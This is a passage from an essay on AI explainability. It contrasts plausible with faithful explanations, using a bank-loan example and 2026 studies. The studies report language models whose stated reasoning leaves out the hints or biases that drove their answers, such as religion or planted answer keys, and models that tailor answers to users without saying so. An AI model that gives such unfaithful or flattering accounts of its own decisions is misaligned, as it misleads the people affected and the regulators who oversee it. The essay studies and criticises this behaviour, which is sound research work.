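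Time was also not a main measure in the experiments on saliency maps, insulin and apartments. Suppose a chart raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to 82%, but takes a minute to read. An officer with 60 applications a day would spend an hour a day reading charts to get about one more decision right. She might do better to spend that hour phoning the employers of a few borderline applicants, or running the network on altered versions of their applications. To find out, the bank would have to compare the chart with other uses of that hour, as well as with no chart.

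## Explanations that satisfy people without matching the model

A loan officer may like a chart that leaves her no better at predicting what the network will do or spotting its mistakes. This possibility is a serious problem for pragmatic accounts, because if the audience decides whether an explanation succeeds, a false explanation that pleases its audience seems to succeed. Kitcher and Salmon raised a similar worry about van Fraassen's theory with their astrological answer to a question about Kennedy's death. The worry is more practical in AI because people who build explanatory devices often want satisfied users and can adjust a device until its users are satisfied.

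### Plausible and faithful explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, or how well it agrees with human reasoning. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's decision.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. If the bank tells the refused applicant that his income was too low, when his income actually raised his score, he will probably believe it, since banks do turn down people on low incomes. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and he might spend a year looking for better-paid work while his debts stay the same. Suppose instead that the network lowers the score of anyone with more than twenty years in one job, because many such borrowers in its training data worked at a factory that closed. An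 explanation that mentioned this would be faithful, but a loan officer might dismiss it as a mistake. Long service is a poor reason to refuse a loan, but she would be wrong to conclude that the network had not used it.

Faithfulness also requires more than agreement between outputs, the usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity. If Rudin is right, ProPublica's model matched COMPAS scores reasonably well but explained them incorrectly.

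Some explanation methods are accepted partly because their explanations look plausible. Mattioli and colleagues observe that most experiments in the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, a way of making saliency maps, were meant to show the visual quality of the maps. People will prefer a map that highlights the horse in a photograph to one that highlights the caption underneath, even if the network relied on the caption. Mattioli and colleagues also mention the risk of "fairwashing", in which a simplified explanation makes an unfair model look fair.

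Páez counts people as understanding a model only if they can use it successfully, so satisfying them is not enough. This rules out some false explanations that people find satisfying, but success depends on whose goal counts. The letter about income doesn't help the applicant, who wants a loan, but it may serve the bank very well if the bank wants fewer complaints.

### Language models that explain their own answers

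Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads each application, decides, and gives its reasons in a paragraph. Researchers call this a self-explanation. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the final answer. Both are easy to read, and the model can rewrite them for a customer or a regulator on request. But the model produces them as it produces any other text, one piece at a time, and this process does not guarantee that they describe what led to the decision. A sentence about debts may appear because such sentences often follow loan refusals.

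In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, and also tested them on hiring and university admissions. To see whether a factor mattered, they made two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. One factor was a single sentence about the applicant's religion.

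Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When two versions of an application got different decisions, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who saw only one version would have had no reason to object.

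The figure of 12.4% may be too low. A language model can decide the same application differently on two runs, so some of the changed decisions probably had nothing to do with religion, and leaving it out of the reasoning in those cases was not an error. But chance should change decisions about equally in both directions, and these changes clearly favoured one side.

Models also differ in which influences their explanations mention. In the hiring test, QwQ-32B showed a 4-percentage-point preference for candidates who spoke better Spanish, but its explanations seldom gave this as a reason. The other six models' explanations cited Spanish often enough that Arcuschin and colleagues did not count it as a hidden influence.

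### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can also test a model's explanation by planting a reason for its answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for a claim that the model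 had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young used another language model as the main judge, and a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases.

People who read only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning passages referred to it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress what they have recognised, but this goes further than the evidence. The prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves little room to explain how the model reached it. The omission still matters when a bank keeps the reasoning and sends its customers only the answer.

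*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three proprietary models on 100 medical exam questions, adding a hint that named one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others, so the disclosure helped only readers who noticed it and knew to distrust the hint.

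In a separate test, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the same models' answers to 30 medical questions posted online. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally highly. The groups were small, and the ratings measure the answers' quality rather than their faithfulness. Still, a pragmatist who relied on patients' approval would have missed differences that the physicians saw.

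### Newer models and subtler influences

More recent open-weight models have a similar problem with influences less obvious than a planted answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's views. This information was either a plain summary of those views or material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

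The researchers tested every model on all four combinations of form and source, so each model's results can be compared across them. They counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. They then checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's views.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views, and also when the information came through a tool. The drop with a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

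A bank's language model would often work under the harder conditions, since it would fetch customers' records through tools and infer much from them. The proprietary models in the hint and loan tests already have successors, whose rates may differ. But the results for the newer open-weight models give no reason to assume that the next release will fix the problem.

### Whether self-explanations help anyone predict

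Tests with hints mostly detect what an explanation leaves out. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls this kind of unfaithfulness "incompleteness" and combines the usual hint test with two other measures. One compares how much each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the explanation cites it as an influence. The other measures whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

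Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that many existing tests suit language models. Answers vary between runs, and removing a comma can change them. A model may also answer from what it learned in training, so its answer can stay the same after researchers delete the words its explanation cited. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer may show that the explanation was unfaithful.

The prediction measure avoids some of these problems, because it needs no hints or deleted words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real datasets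 and differed from the originals in at most two features. If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, if the predictors get 70 cases in 100 right without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information about its behaviour.

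The explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some special access to their own reasons. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a model that had no such access and could only suggest good reasons for the answer. Plausible reasons often predict what a model will do, probably because language models tend to weigh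 similar things. Predictions based on them are likely to fail when a model decides for an unexpected reason.

### The defence of rationalization

Upol Ehsan and colleagues defended plausible explanations before today's language models existed, and proposed rationalization, the technique Páez discusses. They trained a network on people's explanations of their own moves in the video game Frogger, then used it to explain a game-playing program's moves as if a person had made them. They did not claim to reveal the program's calculations. People also explain their behaviour without seeing what happens in their brains, and a non-expert can follow such an explanation immediately.

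This is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to follow a game or work comfortably beside a robot. But when a colleague explains her decision, others can watch what she does next and stop believing her if her actions do not match her explanation. Someone who receives a single letter from a bank cannot check the bank's explanation in this way.

Herrewijnen and colleagues offer a more careful defence. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, rather than as reports of how the model reached its conclusion. A language model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. A loan officer could read a case for refusing an application, check the debts herself and decide whether the case is good. It would not matter where the argument came from, provided she could judge it.

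Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. The defence also does not cover a refused applicant who asks why the bank turned him down. He wants to know what led to the refusal, and a good argument for refusing him does not tell him that if the model's decision rested on something else. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold more generally that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

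### Explanation by dialogue

A language model can also hold a conversation and adapt its explanation as it learns what the user knows. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose building systems around this ability. They observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. The staff wanted plain language and concrete examples, and some needed help with German. They would read a detailed explanation on a quiet evening shift but wanted only the main point when they were busy. A dialogue might meet all these needs, which a fixed chart cannot, and it would let people ask about whatever they had not understood.

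Meske and colleagues want such systems to answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Such an answer suits a nurse who needs to know whether a recommended dose is sensible, but it could badly mislead the refused applicant, because there may be good reasons to refuse him that played no part in the decision.

Dialogue adds another risk, because a user's questions reveal what he expects to hear. One of the experts worried that a system would embellish its answers to accommodate people. Suppose the applicant asks whether he was refused because he changed jobs last year. The system might agree and add that lenders value stability, which is true in general but had no bearing on this decision. His next question will then build on the mistake. Gema and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this could happen. Their models often tailored answers to a user's views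 without recording that they had done so, but the tests covered opinions on contested questions, not explanations of decisions.

Conversations are harder to audit as well. A regulator can check one standard letter against the network and know what every customer has read. If the bank has 10,000 conversations with customers, she has to check a sample, which may miss the ones that misdescribe the network.

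Meske and colleagues list plausibility as one of five requirements, along with fidelity, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge, and usefulness for the decision at hand. They do not want it to replace accuracy. Their paper is a design proposal, and they do not test whether a system that adapts to its users can meet all five.

### Requiring fidelity as well

A pragmatist accused of rewarding persuasion can require an explanation to match the model as well as suit its audience. This position is still pragmatist, because the facts the applicant needs about the network still depend on his question. But the pragmatist can no longer define understanding as success in use alone, because people sometimes succeed with a false account.

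The requirement rules out the letter about income, because the developer can replace the applicant's income with an average one and see the score fall, which shows that his income counted in his favour. How much else it rules out depends on how the bank measures fidelity. Religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by only 3.7 percentage points, so a surrogate that ignored religion could still agree with the great majority of its decisions. To catch the omission, someone has to vary religion and compare the results with the stated reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues automated much of this work by having a language model suggest factors to test, but this method still misses any influence that neither the model nor a person suggests.

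### Requiring success on unchosen tasks

Another reply is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it on tasks that the explainer did not choose. After reading his letter, the applicant could be asked to predict the verdict on ten altered versions of his application, picked by an auditor. A letter that only pleased him would not help him predict those verdicts. The same kind of test exposed GPT-5.2's explanation in the moral dilemma, because the researchers chose the second case.

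This is the best reply for a pragmatist, since it keeps the emphasis on use and prevents the party that wants to look good from choosing the test. But an average score can hide rare failures. If religion matters in a few decisions out of a hundred, someone unaware of its influence will still predict nearly all of them. An explanation can also succeed while naming the wrong one of two factors that usually occur together, unless the auditor includes cases where only one is present. And the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, so their gains do not show how much a loan officer or an applicant would learn.

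### Requiring stated limits

A pragmatist could also accept simplified explanations if they come with a statement of their limits. Under Meske and colleagues' rule, an explanation may omit detail, and it may describe the model more coarsely if it is labelled as an approximation, but it may never give a reason that the model's decision does not support. A short decision tree could meet this standard if the bank told officers that the tree's result differs from the network's on 8% of applications, and on 40% of those near the cut-off.

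The bank can state those limits because the developer has measured them. A language model that leaves religion out of its reasons is unlikely to disclose the omission. The bank also can't rely on asking the model for fuller disclosure. Gema and colleagues instructed their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap in unrecorded tailoring between information from tools and information from users narrowed for seven of the 15 models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the information came from the user. Someone outside the conversation therefore has to test the model and write the warning.

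An explanation could meet all these requirements and still omit something important. Suppose the network refuses a woman partly because of her debts and partly because of her age. The bank's letter mentions only the debts, says it covers only factors she can change, and correctly states how much she must pay off to be approved. The letter is true, and she could pass any test about changes she can make. Meske and colleagues leave it to domain experts and the organisation using the system to decide which factors an explanation must always include, but here that organisation is the bank, which may prefer not to discuss her age. She would find out only if she or a regulator could require the bank to rerun her application with a different date of birth.
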